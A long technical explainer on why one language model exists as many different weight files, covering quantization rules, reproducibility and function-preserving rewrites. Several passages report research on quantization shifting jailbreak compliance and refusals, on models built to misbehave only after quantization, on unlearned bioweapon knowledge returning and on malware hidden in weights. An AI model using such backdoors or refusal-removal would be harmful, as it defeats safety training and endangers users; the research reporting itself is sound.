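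Some tools include the conversion rules for both directions. Forgather's *Model Conversion* describes a program that converts models from Hugging Face's format to Forgather's and back, with `self_attn.q_proj` becoming `attention.query_linear` in Forgather's format. Without such a tool, someone has to work out the rules from the model's architecture and the converter's source code.

The original number type can be hard to recover from the converted file alone. If the last 16 bits of every weight in an FP32 tensor are zero, the tensor probably came from BF16. It could also have been an FP32 tensor whose values all fit in BF16, such as a normalisation tensor containing only ones. The two possible originals hold the same values but store them as different bytes.

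Someone who still has the original model can identify a converted file, even after an irreversible cast, by repeating the conversion. They can run the original through the same version of the converter with the same options, then compare the resulting tensors with those in the file. This works because rounding to the nearest number, with a fixed rule for ties, gives the same result on any machine. Even if the tensors match exactly, the file could have come from a different original that rounds to the same numbers.

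## Quantization: many possible outputs and no way back

Casting a BF16 model to FP16 changes a few weights very slightly, and everyone who does it gets the same numbers. Quantization rounds nearly every weight much more coarsely, and different programs use different rounding rules. Two people who each make a 4-bit copy of the same model can therefore get different weights as well as different bytes.

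People put up with the loss because quantization saves so much memory. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B takes up 14.96 GiB in FP16 and 4.58 GiB in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format, according to *quantize*, the manual for llama.cpp's quantization tool.

### A block of four weights

Most quantizers divide a tensor into small blocks, each with its own scale. They store each weight as a small whole number, called a code, and a program running the model multiplies the code by the block's scale to get an approximate weight. A 4-bit code has 16 possible values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7.

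A block might contain the weights 0.12, −0.50, 0.31 and 0.07. One simple rule uses only the codes from −7 to 7 and sets the scale to the largest magnitude divided by 7, which here is 0.5/7, or about 0.0714. Dividing the weights by this scale gives 1.68, −7, 4.34 and 0.98, which round to the codes 2, −7, 4 and 1.

Q4_0, one of the oldest 4-bit formats in the ggml library, also uses the code −8. To get the scale, ggml divides the weight with the largest magnitude, sign included, by −8. Here the scale is −0.50/−8 = 0.0625. The weights divided by the scale are 1.92, −8, 4.96 and 1.12, which round to the codes 2, −8, 5 and 1.

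| Rule | Scale | Codes | Decoded weights | Bytes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divide by 7 | 0.0714 | 2, −7, 4, 1 | 0.143, −0.500, 0.286, 0.071 | `92 2C CA 91` |
| Q4_0 | 0.0625 | 2, −8, 5, 1 | 0.125, −0.500, 0.3125, 0.0625 | `00 2C DA 90` |

The first two bytes hold the scale in FP16. The other two hold the codes, two per byte, with 8 added to each code so that none is negative. Three of the four bytes differ between the two rules, although both store 4-bit codes in the same layout.

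A Q4_0 block stores 32 weights in 18 bytes, 2 for the scale and 16 for the codes, or 4.5 bits per weight. Q8_0, the matching 8-bit format, divides the largest magnitude by 127 to set its scale, so its steps are much finer.

The Q4_0 label doesn't identify which quantization rule was used. The earliest version of the format left the code −8 unused. llama.cpp's *ggml : use full range for Q4_0 and Q4_2 quantization* later introduced the current rule. The format kept its name, and existing programs could read the new files without an update because reading a block only means multiplying codes by a scale. Quantizing the same model before and after the change therefore produces different Q4_0 files.

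### Why nobody can recover the original

With a scale of 0.0625, every weight from 0.09375 up to just below 0.15625 gets the code 2. That range contains 96 BF16 numbers, and the file doesn't record which one the model had. Another 32 BF16 numbers share the code 5, and 192 share the code 1. Only the weight with the largest magnitude is certain, because −0.50 is the only BF16 number that produces this scale. About 590,000 different sets of four BF16 weights (96 × 32 × 192) therefore lead to the same four bytes. A full block of 32 BF16 weights shrinks from 512 bits to 144, so the number of possible originals is far larger.

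Quantization therefore erases some edits to the original. If the weight 0.12 becomes 0.13, the block keeps exactly the same bytes. But if the largest weight changes from −0.50 to −0.50390625, the next BF16 number, the scale rises to 0.06298828125 and its first byte changes from `00` to `08`. All four codes stay the same, but all four decoded weights grow by 0.8%. A model with billions of weights has hundreds of millions of blocks, so further training will almost certainly change some of them, which changes the file hash.

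Expanding a 4-bit file back to BF16 restores its size but not its precision, because each block of the new file still holds at most 16 different values.

Quantizing such a file again can do further damage, as people found with Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot AI had trained this model to tolerate 4-bit rounding and released it already rounded, in blocks of 32. To make GGUF files, people expanded the weights to BF16 and quantized them again as Q4_0. In *Q4_0=INT4?*, ChuckMcSneed asked whether this was lossless. Early measurements suggested it wasn't, because the Q4_0 version predicted text worse than an 8-bit copy made from the same BF16 weights.

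The likely reason was again the unused code. In *Kimi-K2-Thinking-GGUF*, a page of quantized copies, ubergarm suspected that Moonshot had used only 15 of the 16 codes. Suppose the released model holds the decoded weights of the divide-by-7 rule in the table above. Q4_0 would give them the codes 2, −8, 5 and 1, moving the third weight from 0.286 to 0.3125, away from the value the model was trained to use. A one-line patch to the Q4_0 rule brought the perplexity level with that of the 8-bit copy. The patched tensors still carry the type Q4_0, so at least three rules have produced tensors with that label.

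### Scales that depend on a search

The newer k-quant formats choose their scales more carefully. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, a comparison of llama.cpp's formats, describes them as using super-blocks of 256 weights that contain smaller blocks. In Q4_K, a super-block has eight blocks of 32. Each block has its own 6-bit scale and 6-bit minimum, and two FP16 numbers shared by the super-block set the size of both. The decoded weight is

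d × scale × code − d_min × minimum,

where d and d_min are the two shared numbers. Subtracting a minimum helps when a block's weights aren't centred on zero.

Dividing the largest weight by a fixed number doesn't always give the best scale. For each block, the standard Q4_K routine in ggml tries 21 slightly different scales and keeps the one with the smallest total error, counting errors in large weights more heavily. The programmers chose the number of trials and the weighting, and they could change either in a later version without changing how programs read the files.

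An importance matrix makes the choice depend on data. According to its documentation, llama.cpp's importance-matrix tool runs the model on a text and sums the squares of the inputs to each tensor. These sums matter because an error in a weight gets multiplied by the weight's input, so the same error does a hundred times as much harm if the input is a hundred times larger.

In the four-weight block, a scale of 0.0625 gives a total squared error of 0.0000875, and a scale of 0.06 gives 0.0006. Suppose the squared inputs to the first weight, 0.12, are on average 100 times as large as those to the others, so its squared error counts 100 times as much. The total for 0.0625 rises to about 0.0026, while the total for 0.06 stays at 0.0006 because that scale reproduces 0.12 exactly. The codes are 2, −8, 5 and 1 in both cases, but the stored scale differs.

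The user chooses the text used to compute an importance matrix, how much of it to process, and whether to combine several matrices, so people who follow the same instructions with different texts get different files. With an importance matrix, ggml also switches to a separate Q4_K routine that tries 37 scales instead of 21, so even a matrix with equal values for every input could change the result.

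GPTQ, another widely used method, also needs sample text (calibration data). It rounds a matrix column by column and adjusts the columns it hasn't yet rounded to make up for the errors so far. Under the divide-by-7 rule, 0.12 becomes 0.143, which is about 0.023 too high. If the inputs multiplied by 0.12 and 0.31 are nearly always equal in the calibration data, GPTQ lowers 0.31 by about 0.023 before rounding it. The codes therefore depend on the calibration data and on the order in which GPTQ rounds the columns.

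AWQ protects the weights that matter most by enlarging them before rounding. It finds these weights from the model's activations on example data, according to Qwen's documentation. If AWQ doubles 0.12 to 0.24, the divide-by-7 rule gives it the code 3, which decodes to 0.214. Halving that gives 0.107, so the error falls from 0.023 to 0.013. The same documentation shows how to apply AWQ's scaling and then quantize to a GGUF format, which produces another version.

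### One label, many recipes

A quantized file usually mixes several number types. Q4_K_M, for example, stores most matrices as Q4_K and some of the more sensitive ones with more bits. *ggml : add SOTA 2,3,4,5,6 bit k-quantizations* introduced these formats in llama.cpp, with the convention of using Q5_K for the output matrix regardless of the type used for the rest. The quantization tool has options to turn off such mixtures and to set the type of individual tensors. The GGUF specification from ggml leaves the choice of mixture to "user code". It also allows the details of a quantization scheme to change under the same name, as long as the file records a new version number.

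Supplying an importance matrix can also change the mixture of quantization types. A development note in llama.cpp's *ggml quants* describes storing an eighth of the matrices of one kind as Q5_K if the user has not provided an importance matrix.

Publishers also change their own recipes. After the Q4_0 patch, ubergarm replaced a 474.8 GiB version of Kimi K2 Thinking, called IQ3_K, with a 459.4 GiB version of the same name. In *Kimi K2.5 THIREUS Q4 0 SPECIAL SPLIT*, Thireus splits a later Kimi model into 1,097 shards so that users can quantize tensors individually and combine the results. With only two choices for each of a thousand tensors, there are about 10^301 possible models.

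Some formats exist for particular hardware. In a forum thread, *New quantization methods for llama.cpp*, users of Ampere's server processors discuss a format labeled "Q4_K tiled by 4 rows" in the software. The GGUF specification also once listed several rearranged versions of Q4_0, but the project has since removed them.

Sometimes a file's label is wrong. In a Hugging Face discussion of molbal's MiniMax-H3 files, a user reported that a file labeled Q8_0 crashed on an Apple computer and had the same hash as a file with a different label. The user suspected that molbal had uploaded one file under two names. Molbal agreed and replaced the file.

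### When a repeat run gives the same bytes

Rounding needs no random numbers, so quantization can be repeatable. A comment in ggml's source code calls the plain Q4_0 and Q8_0 routines the reference for "deterministic creation of model files". Each block depends only on its own weights, so splitting the work among more processor threads shouldn't change the result.

The k-quant search is a little less reproducible. It adds up many small errors and compares the totals. Different compilers can arrange these sums differently, and a difference in the last digit could occasionally change which of two almost equally good scales the search picks. Running the same program twice on the same computer avoids this problem.

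Calibration is harder to repeat because a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order from a CPU or another GPU, and get slightly different totals. Recomputing an importance matrix from the same text may therefore produce a slightly different matrix. Reusing an existing importance-matrix file avoids this problem.

| Method | What the result depends on besides the weights | Same tensor bytes from a repeat run? |
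| --- | --- | --- |
| Q4_0 or Q8_0, no importance matrix | Software version | Yes, normally on any machine |
| k-quants, no importance matrix | Software version and type mixture | Yes with the same program, very likely otherwise |
| k-quants with an importance matrix | Also the matrix | Yes with the same matrix file, not reliably with a recomputed one |
| GPTQ and AWQ | Calibration data, settings, software and often the GPU | Not reliably |
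| Custom recipes | All of these, plus the type of each tensor | Only with the full recipe and every input |

The table covers only tensor bytes. llama.cpp's *quantize.cpp* also defines metadata entries for the names of the importance-matrix file and the dataset used to compute it. Renaming the matrix file before a run can therefore change the quantized file's hash without changing any tensor.

Repeating the conversion can identify a cast model, and it is also a good way to identify a plain Q8_0 file. It is much less useful for a GPTQ file if the publisher didn't say which calibration data they used.

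Different methods can also give very different results within one format. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, made three 4-bit copies of the chat model Qwen2.5-3B, all with blocks of 64 weights and 4.5 bits per weight. Kaya then measured how much less probability each copy assigned to the original model's replies. The loss was 0.144 nats per token for plain rounding and 0.080 for AWQ, where a loss of 0.1 nats means about 10% less probability per token on average. The GPTQ copy lost 9.3 nats per token, which made it useless, and Kaya treated it as a failed build and left it out of the later tests. The same software's GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B worked normally.

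### How many files one model has

By a rough count, Llama 3.1 8B has 27 quantized formats. The llama.cpp manual lists 23 of them, from about 2 to 8.5 bits per weight, and Kurt's tests include four older ones. Kurt alone published 13 quantized copies of the Instruct version, which is tuned to follow instructions.

If five regular publishers each offer 20 formats, using their own importance matrices, and 50 occasional ones offer two each, that makes 200 distinct GGUF files. GPTQ and AWQ versions, copies for other software and corrected uploads add more, so a few hundred is a reasonable guess for one popular model. This excludes fine-tuned versions of the model, each of which can have its own set.

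New files are also easy to make. Hugging Face hosts a page where anyone can quantize a model without installing anything. The page updates to llama.cpp's latest code every six hours, so two people who quantize the same model to the same format a month apart may be using different versions of llama.cpp.

### How closely the copies follow the original

Perplexity gives a first idea of how much quality a model loses when it is quantized. The figures below come from Kurt, from *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) and from ubergarm's *Kimi-K2.6-GGUF*. They can be compared only between versions of the same model.

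| Model | Format | Bits per weight | Perplexity | Perplexity of the reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Q8_0 | 8.5 | 7.33 | 7.32 (FP16) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Q4_K_M | 4.9 | 7.56 | 7.32 (FP16) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Q3_K_S | 3.6 | 8.96 | 7.32 (FP16) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GPTQ | 4.1 | 11.96 | 11.01 (BF16) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HPTQ | 2.1 | 22.58 | 11.01 (BF16) |
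| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GPTQ | 2.1 | 357.69 | 11.01 (BF16) |
| Kimi K2.6 | IQ2_KS mixture | 2.3 | 2.67 | 1.84 (4-bit release) |

The difference is tiny at 8 bits and small at 4 bits, but at 2 bits it depends heavily on the method. A perplexity of 357.69 means that the model's prediction of the next token is about as uncertain as a choice among 358 equally likely tokens. HPTQ, another method tested in the same paper, does far better with the same number of bits. Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion weights, degrades much less at 2.3 bits than the small Llama model does at 2.1.

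Test scores follow a similar pattern. Kurt's average scores across five benchmarks were 69.47 for the original, 69.41 for Q8_0, 69.15 for Q4_K_M and 65.49 for Q3_K_S. One 5-bit version scored 69.92, slightly above the original, which Kurt attributes to the limited number of test questions.

KL divergence compares the two models more directly, by measuring how far the copy's next-token probabilities are from the original's at each token. It is zero if they are identical. *INT v.s. FP* (2025) reports average divergences for Llama-3.1-8B in formats from 8 to 4 bits. The largest, 0.012, is about 150 times the smallest, 0.00008.

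Averages like these can hide changes in individual answers. If a copy gets 100 questions wrong that the original got right, and 100 right that the original got wrong, its accuracy stays the same although 200 answers have changed. Dutta and colleagues called such changes "flips", according to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026). *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) describes the flip rate as the sum of the changes in both directions. The change in accuracy is the difference between them.

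Quantizing a model to 8 bits changes about 1 in 100 of its answers. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compares three models with their Q8_0 copies on 307,900 multiple-choice decisions. Each copy chose the same answer as its original 98.9% to 99.2% of the time. Accuracy changed by at most 0.018 percentage points, because roughly 1,000 decisions changed from right to wrong and about the same number changed from wrong to right. The copies agreed with the originals least often on questions that asked for a score, where neighbouring scores often had similar probabilities.

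*BEFORE THE FLIP* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) found that 4-bit quantization changed 265 of 9,000 yes-or-no answers about images (2.9%), again with almost no change in accuracy. Quantization probably affects answers to harder questions more. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites earlier work on GPTQ in which 4-bit models lost the most confidence on questions where the original model was already unsure.

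Longer texts diverge much more, because each token a model writes affects the ones after it. Kaya had three small chat models and their 8-bit copies continue the same harmful replies. Only 8%, 35% and 7% of the copies' texts matched the originals' token for token. Two of the originals reproduced their own replies every time when run again on 100 of the prompts, so the differences came from the 8-bit rounding. The share of harmful replies was nearly the same for the originals and the copies.

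### Changes in what a model refuses

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and quantization can change how often they do. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format, based on six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine of them, text quality stayed within 2 points of the original's or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, even though its replies scored 8 points higher than the original's on BERTScore, a measure of how closely a text matches a reference answer.

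Seven of those nine copies used AWQ or GPTQ, and the other two used 2-bit or 3-bit GGUF formats. None of the Q4_K_M or Q8_0 copies showed the pattern. An AI model judged the replies, which is a weakness, but all nine results held after a second AI model rechecked 11,470 of them.

Kaya's experiment is smaller but explains more. It covers three models with 3 to 4 billion weights and includes 8-bit copies as a baseline. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of a set of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), while its plain 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it had become more cautious, not simply better at spotting harm. Qwen2.5-3B changed in the other direction on a different test. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a harmful reply, the original continued it 18.0% of the time and the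 4-bit copy 24.2%. Human labels pointed to a larger increase, but with a wide margin of error.

Kaya then tested whether any error of the same size would have caused these shifts in behaviour. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights, or replacing them with random noise of the same size, produced almost no shift on average. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the shifts, and scaling the errors scaled the shifts roughly in proportion. The shifts therefore came from the particular errors in each copy. The llama.cpp project's Q4_K_M copies, which have different rounding errors, showed neither shift.

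The two studies agree about Q4_K_M but not about AWQ. Kadadekar found that the refusal rate on harmful requests was 23 percentage points lower for an AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B, while Kaya found no significant shift in an AWQ copy of the same model. The researchers used different prompts and quantization software, and either could explain the conflicting results. Calibration data may also matter. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports that the choice of data had a large effect on safety for AQLM, a method that trains the model further after quantizing it.

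Work cited by Kaya has shown that someone can also deliberately prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after quantization.

### Knowledge that comes back

Developers sometimes try to remove specific knowledge from a trained model, such as the text of copyrighted books or information useful for making biological weapons. This is called unlearning, and it usually means training the model a little further. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that quantization can partly undo it. In one test on books, the model retained 13% of the knowledge after unlearning, but about 89% after quantization.

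The size of the effect varies. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) found that unlearned models tested on news articles retained on average 13% of the knowledge at full precision and 54% at 4 bits. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found a much smaller recovery of 0.06 to 0.07 on questions about biological weapons.

This happens because unlearning methods make only small changes, to avoid damaging the rest of the model, and quantization often rounds small changes away, as it did the change from 0.12 to 0.13. *Forgetting That Sticks* estimates that unlearning changes each weight of Llama-3.1-8B by about 0.000001, while the steps of a common 4-bit format are about 0.00084 wide. On that estimate, only about 1 weight in 840 would get a different code. The 0.000001 figure is probably too low for some weights, because BF16 would also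 round away most changes that small, yet the unlearning worked in BF16.

The quantized copies of a model before and after unlearning can therefore be more alike than the two originals. Their hashes will still differ, because a difference in 1 of every 840 weights means more than 9 million differing weights in a model with 8 billion. But a platform that considers the unlearned model safe can't assume that a 4-bit copy is safe too, even if the copy is correctly labeled as coming from the unlearned model.

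### When "functionally identical" is fair

People already accept small differences in output when they run the same weights with different software. *Chinese Decision* compares these differences with those from quantization across 1,200 decisions by its largest model. Moving the BF16 weights from one program to another changed 0.83% of the top answers, the same share as converting them to Q8_0 without changing the program.

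It is fair to call a good 8-bit copy functionally identical to the original for most purposes, since the original's own output varies about as much when it runs on a different system. The main exception is a task that needs exactly the same text, such as reproducing a particular reply as evidence.

At 4 bits, the phrase reasonably describes a well-made copy's general abilities but not its safety. It also shouldn't be applied to one 4-bit copy based on tests of another, because testing a Q4_K_M file provides little information about refusals in a GPTQ file of the same model. At 2 bits, the phrase nearly always overstates the similarity, though a very large model may still be useful.

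How much this matters depends on why someone is matching models. If a platform has removed a model because of what it can do, there is good reason to remove its 4-bit copies too, because they can do nearly all of the same things. But if a developer has approved a model because it reliably refuses harmful requests, each 4-bit copy needs its own test.

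## Small noise and rewrites that leave the output unchanged

Quantization changes a model's weights enough to alter some of its answers. Much smaller changes also give the file a new hash, and some rewrites change most of the bytes without changing what the model computes.

### One bit in one weight

The first weight in PyTorch's toy model is 0.14. Flipping its lowest bit changes its first FP32 byte from `29` to `28` and lowers the weight by about 0.000000015. Nobody would notice the effect on the output, but the file's digest changes completely.

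Each lowest bit can be 0 or 1, so n weights whose lowest bit doesn't matter allow 2^n different files. The toy model's thirteen weights allow 8,192. For a model with 7 billion weights, the number of files has about 2.1 billion digits.

Whether the lowest bit matters depends partly on the number type. In BF16, which has only seven fraction bits, flipping the lowest one changes a weight by 0.4% to 0.8%. If the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, as in the earlier example, the typical change is about 0.0001. That is tiny for one weight but could add up across billions of them.

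### How much noise models tolerate

Researchers test this by adding a separate random number to each weight. They usually draw these numbers from a normal distribution centered on zero, whose standard deviation sets the size of the noise.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, tested the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B this way. With noise of 0.001, its scores for safety, mathematics and general knowledge did not change at all. Its coding score held up at first, then collapsed:

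| Noise | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

Randomizing the lowest BF16 bit of every weight would add errors about a tenth as large as the 0.001 noise, so it would probably change all four scores very little.

The text can change even when the scores stay the same. Chen and colleagues asked several noisy copies for help hacking a government database. The copies refused, as the original did, but often in different words. When the researchers measured the probabilities behind the answers instead of counting correct answers, the results changed smoothly with the noise, with no flat region.

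Larger models tolerate more noise. The 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model had a stable range nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight one, while the smallest, with half a billion weights, had hardly any. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added noise of 0.005 to models from the same family. Many noisy copies of the larger models matched or beat the original on a particular task, although copies that improved on one task often got worse at others. Some of the gains came from putting answers in the expected format.

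Other models tolerate different amounts of noise. Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller = Weaker?*, tested twelve models on programming problems and found that the performance of full-precision versions generally collapsed at noise of 0.005 or more. Quantized versions seemed sturdier, but the comparison may be unfair because the researchers added noise only to weights that training could update, which probably left out the quantized weights.

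Image classifiers vary even more in how much noise they tolerate. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports the smallest tested noise that lowered each of five models' accuracy by at least ten percentage points. It ranged from 0.001 for ResNet-50 to 0.02 for EfficientNet-B0. At 0.002, the accuracy of a third model, RepVGG-A2, fell from 77% to almost zero.

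These results are for random noise, which mostly misses the directions that do the most damage. When Chen and colleagues searched for the worst possible change, even the smallest step they tested destroyed all the capabilities they measured. Training can also move weights in harmful directions. Noise of 0.003 moves Qwen2.5-7B's weights a distance of about 251 (the square root of the summed squared changes), while a short round of training on harmful examples moved them only 0.071. Moving them further in that direction quickly removed the model's refusals but left its other scores intact. A small difference in weights is therefore weak evidence that two models behave alike.

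Security researchers showed early on that part of a weight file can be overwritten with little loss of accuracy. In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) hid 36.9 MB of malware in a 178 MB image classifier and reduced its accuracy by less than 1%. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) overwrote the lowest bits of all the weights in various layers and found that the models needed only limited precision.

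### A few weights that matter greatly

A large error in a single weight can do more harm than small errors in all of them. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set one weight of the language model Mistral-7B to zero. Its accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from 80.3% to 25.6%, about the same as guessing. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised the perplexity from 13 to 47,951. Three other models also broke down after losing two to six weights.

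Zeroing the largest weights in five more models had no effect. This doesn't prove that those models have no weights that would break them if zeroed, because the researchers chose the weights differently in the models that broke down. There, they zeroed weights that earlier work had found by tracing unusually large activations, the intermediate values a model computes.

The position of a changed bit also matters. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.10009765625 into 6,560 in FP16 and about 3.4 × 10^37 in BF16. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) describes simulated bit flips during FP16 calculations. The effects of most flips faded as the calculation went on, but the effects of flips in the highest exponent bit did not. In one test, such flips left a model with 63% accuracy, compared with 80% to 93% for flips elsewhere.

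*Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials with random bit flips in stored, quantized weights. The flips did little harm in most trials, but in 26 they raised perplexity above 100. The researchers traced some of these failures to a single bit.

This hardly changes the number of nearly equivalent files. Setting an important weight to zero is a far bigger change than flipping its lowest bit, and even leaving six important weights untouched would only divide 2^n by 64. But a file that differs from a known one in a single weight could hold a badly damaged model.

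### Reordering hidden units

Noise changes what a model computes, if only slightly. Other rewrites preserve the output exactly, at least in exact arithmetic. The simplest example is a block with two layers:

y = W2 f(W1 x)

The matrix W1 turns the input x into a list of intermediate numbers, called hidden units. The function f acts on each one separately, and W2 combines the results.

Let P be a matrix that puts the hidden units in a different order, and P⁻¹ the matrix that restores the old order. Because f treats every unit alike, reordering before or after applying it gives the same result, so f(Pz) = P f(z) for any list of numbers z. Therefore

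(W2 P⁻¹) f(P W1 x) = W2 P⁻¹ P f(W1 x) = W2 f(W1 x).

The rewritten file stores P W1 and W2 P⁻¹ in place of W1 and W2. If the first layer has biases, they move with their units.

A block with two hidden units gives a numerical example of this. The input is (2, 1), and f is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Version | Rows of W1 | W2 | Hidden units | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
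| Original | (1, 2) and (3, −1) | (4, 5) | 4 and 5 | 16 + 25 = 41 |
| Reordered | (3, −1) and (1, 2) | (5, 4) | 5 and 4 | 25 + 16 = 41 |
| Rescaled | (2, 4) and (3, −1) | (2, 5) | 8 and 5 | 16 + 25 = 41 |

The n hidden units in a layer can be put in n! (n factorial) different orders. Layers can be reordered independently, so their counts multiply (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026, *Interfaces and Modules*). Llama 2 7B has 11,008 hidden units in each of its 32 layers (Thakur and Khoury, 2026, *Training Leaves Traces*). That allows about 10^39,700 orders in one layer and about 10^1,270,000 in the whole model. Every order gives a different file unless two units have identical weights.

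This is far fewer than the 2^n files that differ in their lowest bits, but all of them compute exactly the same function. They can also look very different from the original. When Thakur and Khoury reordered the hidden units of four public models, a standard weight similarity score lost over 93% of its signal.

### Rescaling hidden units

The last row of the table doubles the first hidden unit and halves the weight that multiplies it. Any positive factor c can replace 2 without changing the output if the activation function f satisfies f(cz) = c f(z), as ReLU does.

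Many language models use smoother functions, such as GELU and SiLU, which don't have this property. Doubling SiLU's input from 1 to 2 raises its output from about 0.73 to about 1.76, which is more than double. Kozyra and Bronstein show that only a factor of 1 works for such functions. For the tanh function, the factor can be 1 or −1.

Llama's feed-forward layers use SiLU but still allow rescaling, because they have a third matrix. Each hidden unit is the product of two numbers, and only one of them goes through SiLU. Doubling the weights that produce the other number and halving the weights that multiply the product leaves the output unchanged.

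Infinitely many factors are possible in exact arithmetic, but most would require rounding the weights in a real file. Powers of two normally don't, because they change only the exponent bits. Choosing a factor of 1 or 2 for each of the 11,008 hidden units gives about 10^3,314 versions of one Llama layer. Their outputs should match to the last bit unless a number becomes too large or too small for its type.

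### Attention heads and rotations

Attention heads can also be reordered without changing the output, as long as all the matrices belonging to a head move together (*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, 2025). A layer with 32 separate heads has about 2.6 × 10^35 possible orders.

Within an attention head, the query and key matrices affect the output only through their product. Kozyra and Bronstein note that multiplying one of them by any invertible matrix therefore leaves the output unchanged, as long as the other is adjusted to cancel the change. The value matrix and the output matrix that follows it allow the same kind of rewrite. Llama models allow fewer rewrites of the query and key matrices, because each rewrite must also preserve the effect of the model's position-dependent rotations.

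Some stored numbers have no effect on the output. In GPT-2, an older language model, adding any fixed list of numbers to an attention head's key biases changes all the scores the head compares by the same amount. Attention depends only on the differences between those scores, so the output stays the same. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 768 key biases each, so 9,216 of its stored numbers could take almost any value. The weights that multiply a ReLU unit's output also have no effect if the unit is zero for every possible input.

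A rotation can also be applied across the whole model. Between layers, a language model carries a list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. This list can be rotated as a vector if every matrix that reads it or writes to it is changed to match. The output stays the same only if the model's normalisation steps are compatible with the rotation.

Many models use RMSNorm, which divides the list by its overall size. Rotation doesn't change that size. For example, a quarter turn takes (3, 4) to (−4, 3), and both have length 5. But RMSNorm usually also multiplies each number by its own learned scale. With scales of 1 and 2, (3, 4) becomes (3, 8). Rotating (3, 4) by a quarter turn first, applying the same scales and then rotating back gives (6, 4) instead.

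For this reason, Thakur and Khoury say that rotation doesn't preserve the function of models such as Llama and Mistral. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that the learned scales can be absorbed into neighbouring matrices. Both claims can be true because rotation changes the function of the models as published, but not of the exact equivalents made by absorbing the scales. Models that use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average, have such equivalents too, because that step can be absorbed.

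Reordering only moves existing numbers, while rotation combines them into new ones that usually need rounding. Theus and colleagues also show that the residual stream can be rotated into a larger space, so two equivalent models can have tensors of different shapes.

### Differences in the last digits

Computers round as they add, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In FP16, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, because the format can't represent 2,049. Adding another 1 still gives 2,048. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and adding that to 2,048 gives 2,050.

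Reordering hidden units can cause the same kind of difference, though usually a much smaller one. Thakur and Khoury found that the outputs of their rewritten models changed by at most 0.0001. If two possible next tokens are almost tied, a change that small could still affect which one the model picks, just as running the same weights on different software can.

### Rewrites in ordinary engineering

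People often make these rewrites for practical reasons. The row reordering in llama.cpp's converter and the rescaling in AWQ are two examples.

Other quantization methods, such as QuaRot and SpinQuant (both 2024), use rotations. A single large weight gives its whole block a large scale, so the smaller weights are rounded less accurately. Rotation spreads the large weight across the block. For example, a block with the weights 4, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25 has a scale of 0.571 under the divide-by-7 rule, and the three small weights round to zero. One suitable rotation changes the weights to 2.375, 1.875, 1.875 and 1.875, which lowers the scale to 0.339. The total squared error falls from 0.19 to 0.08, and rotating back doesn't increase it.

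Engineers also align models before merging them. Two models trained separately may do similar things with their hidden units in a different order, so averaging their weights without aligning them first can produce a model that works much worse than either. Theus and colleagues reordered and rotated one model to match the other before merging them. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) also uses rotation for this purpose.

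These tools don't always apply the same rewrite. QuaRot's rotations are partly random, while SpinQuant learns its rotations from sample text. Two people who start with the same model can therefore have different weights even before rounding.

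## Hashing the tensors instead of the file

A hash function accepts any sequence of bytes, so a program can hash only the parts of a weight file that matter to its user. If it skips the author's name, for example, correcting the name won't change the digest. Several tools identify models this way. They still require an exact match, but only between the bytes they hash.

### Hashing the tensors in a GGUF file

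The llama.cpp project includes a program called gguf-hash. In the commit that added it, the developers explained that ordinary hashing programs are not ideal for checking whether a model's tensors are unchanged after a metadata update.

The source code, Debian's *gguf-hash.cpp*, shows that the program hashes each tensor's data separately, in the order the file lists the tensors, and adds the same data to a running hash of the whole model. Neither hash includes names, shapes, number types, any other metadata, padding or any bytes after the last tensor.

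Suppose a GGUF file holds the two tensors from the earlier worked example, `l0.bias` and `l0.weight`, in FP32. The program computes one digest from the first tensor's 8 bytes, one from the second tensor's 32 bytes and one from all 40. Correcting the author's name in the metadata changes none of them. Reversing the order of the tensors changes only the digest of all 40 bytes. If one weight changes, the separate digests show which tensor it belongs to.

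The program can save its digests as a list, called a manifest, and check a file against it later. But each line of the manifest includes the file's name, so if someone renames the file, the program finds no entry for it, even though every digest would match.

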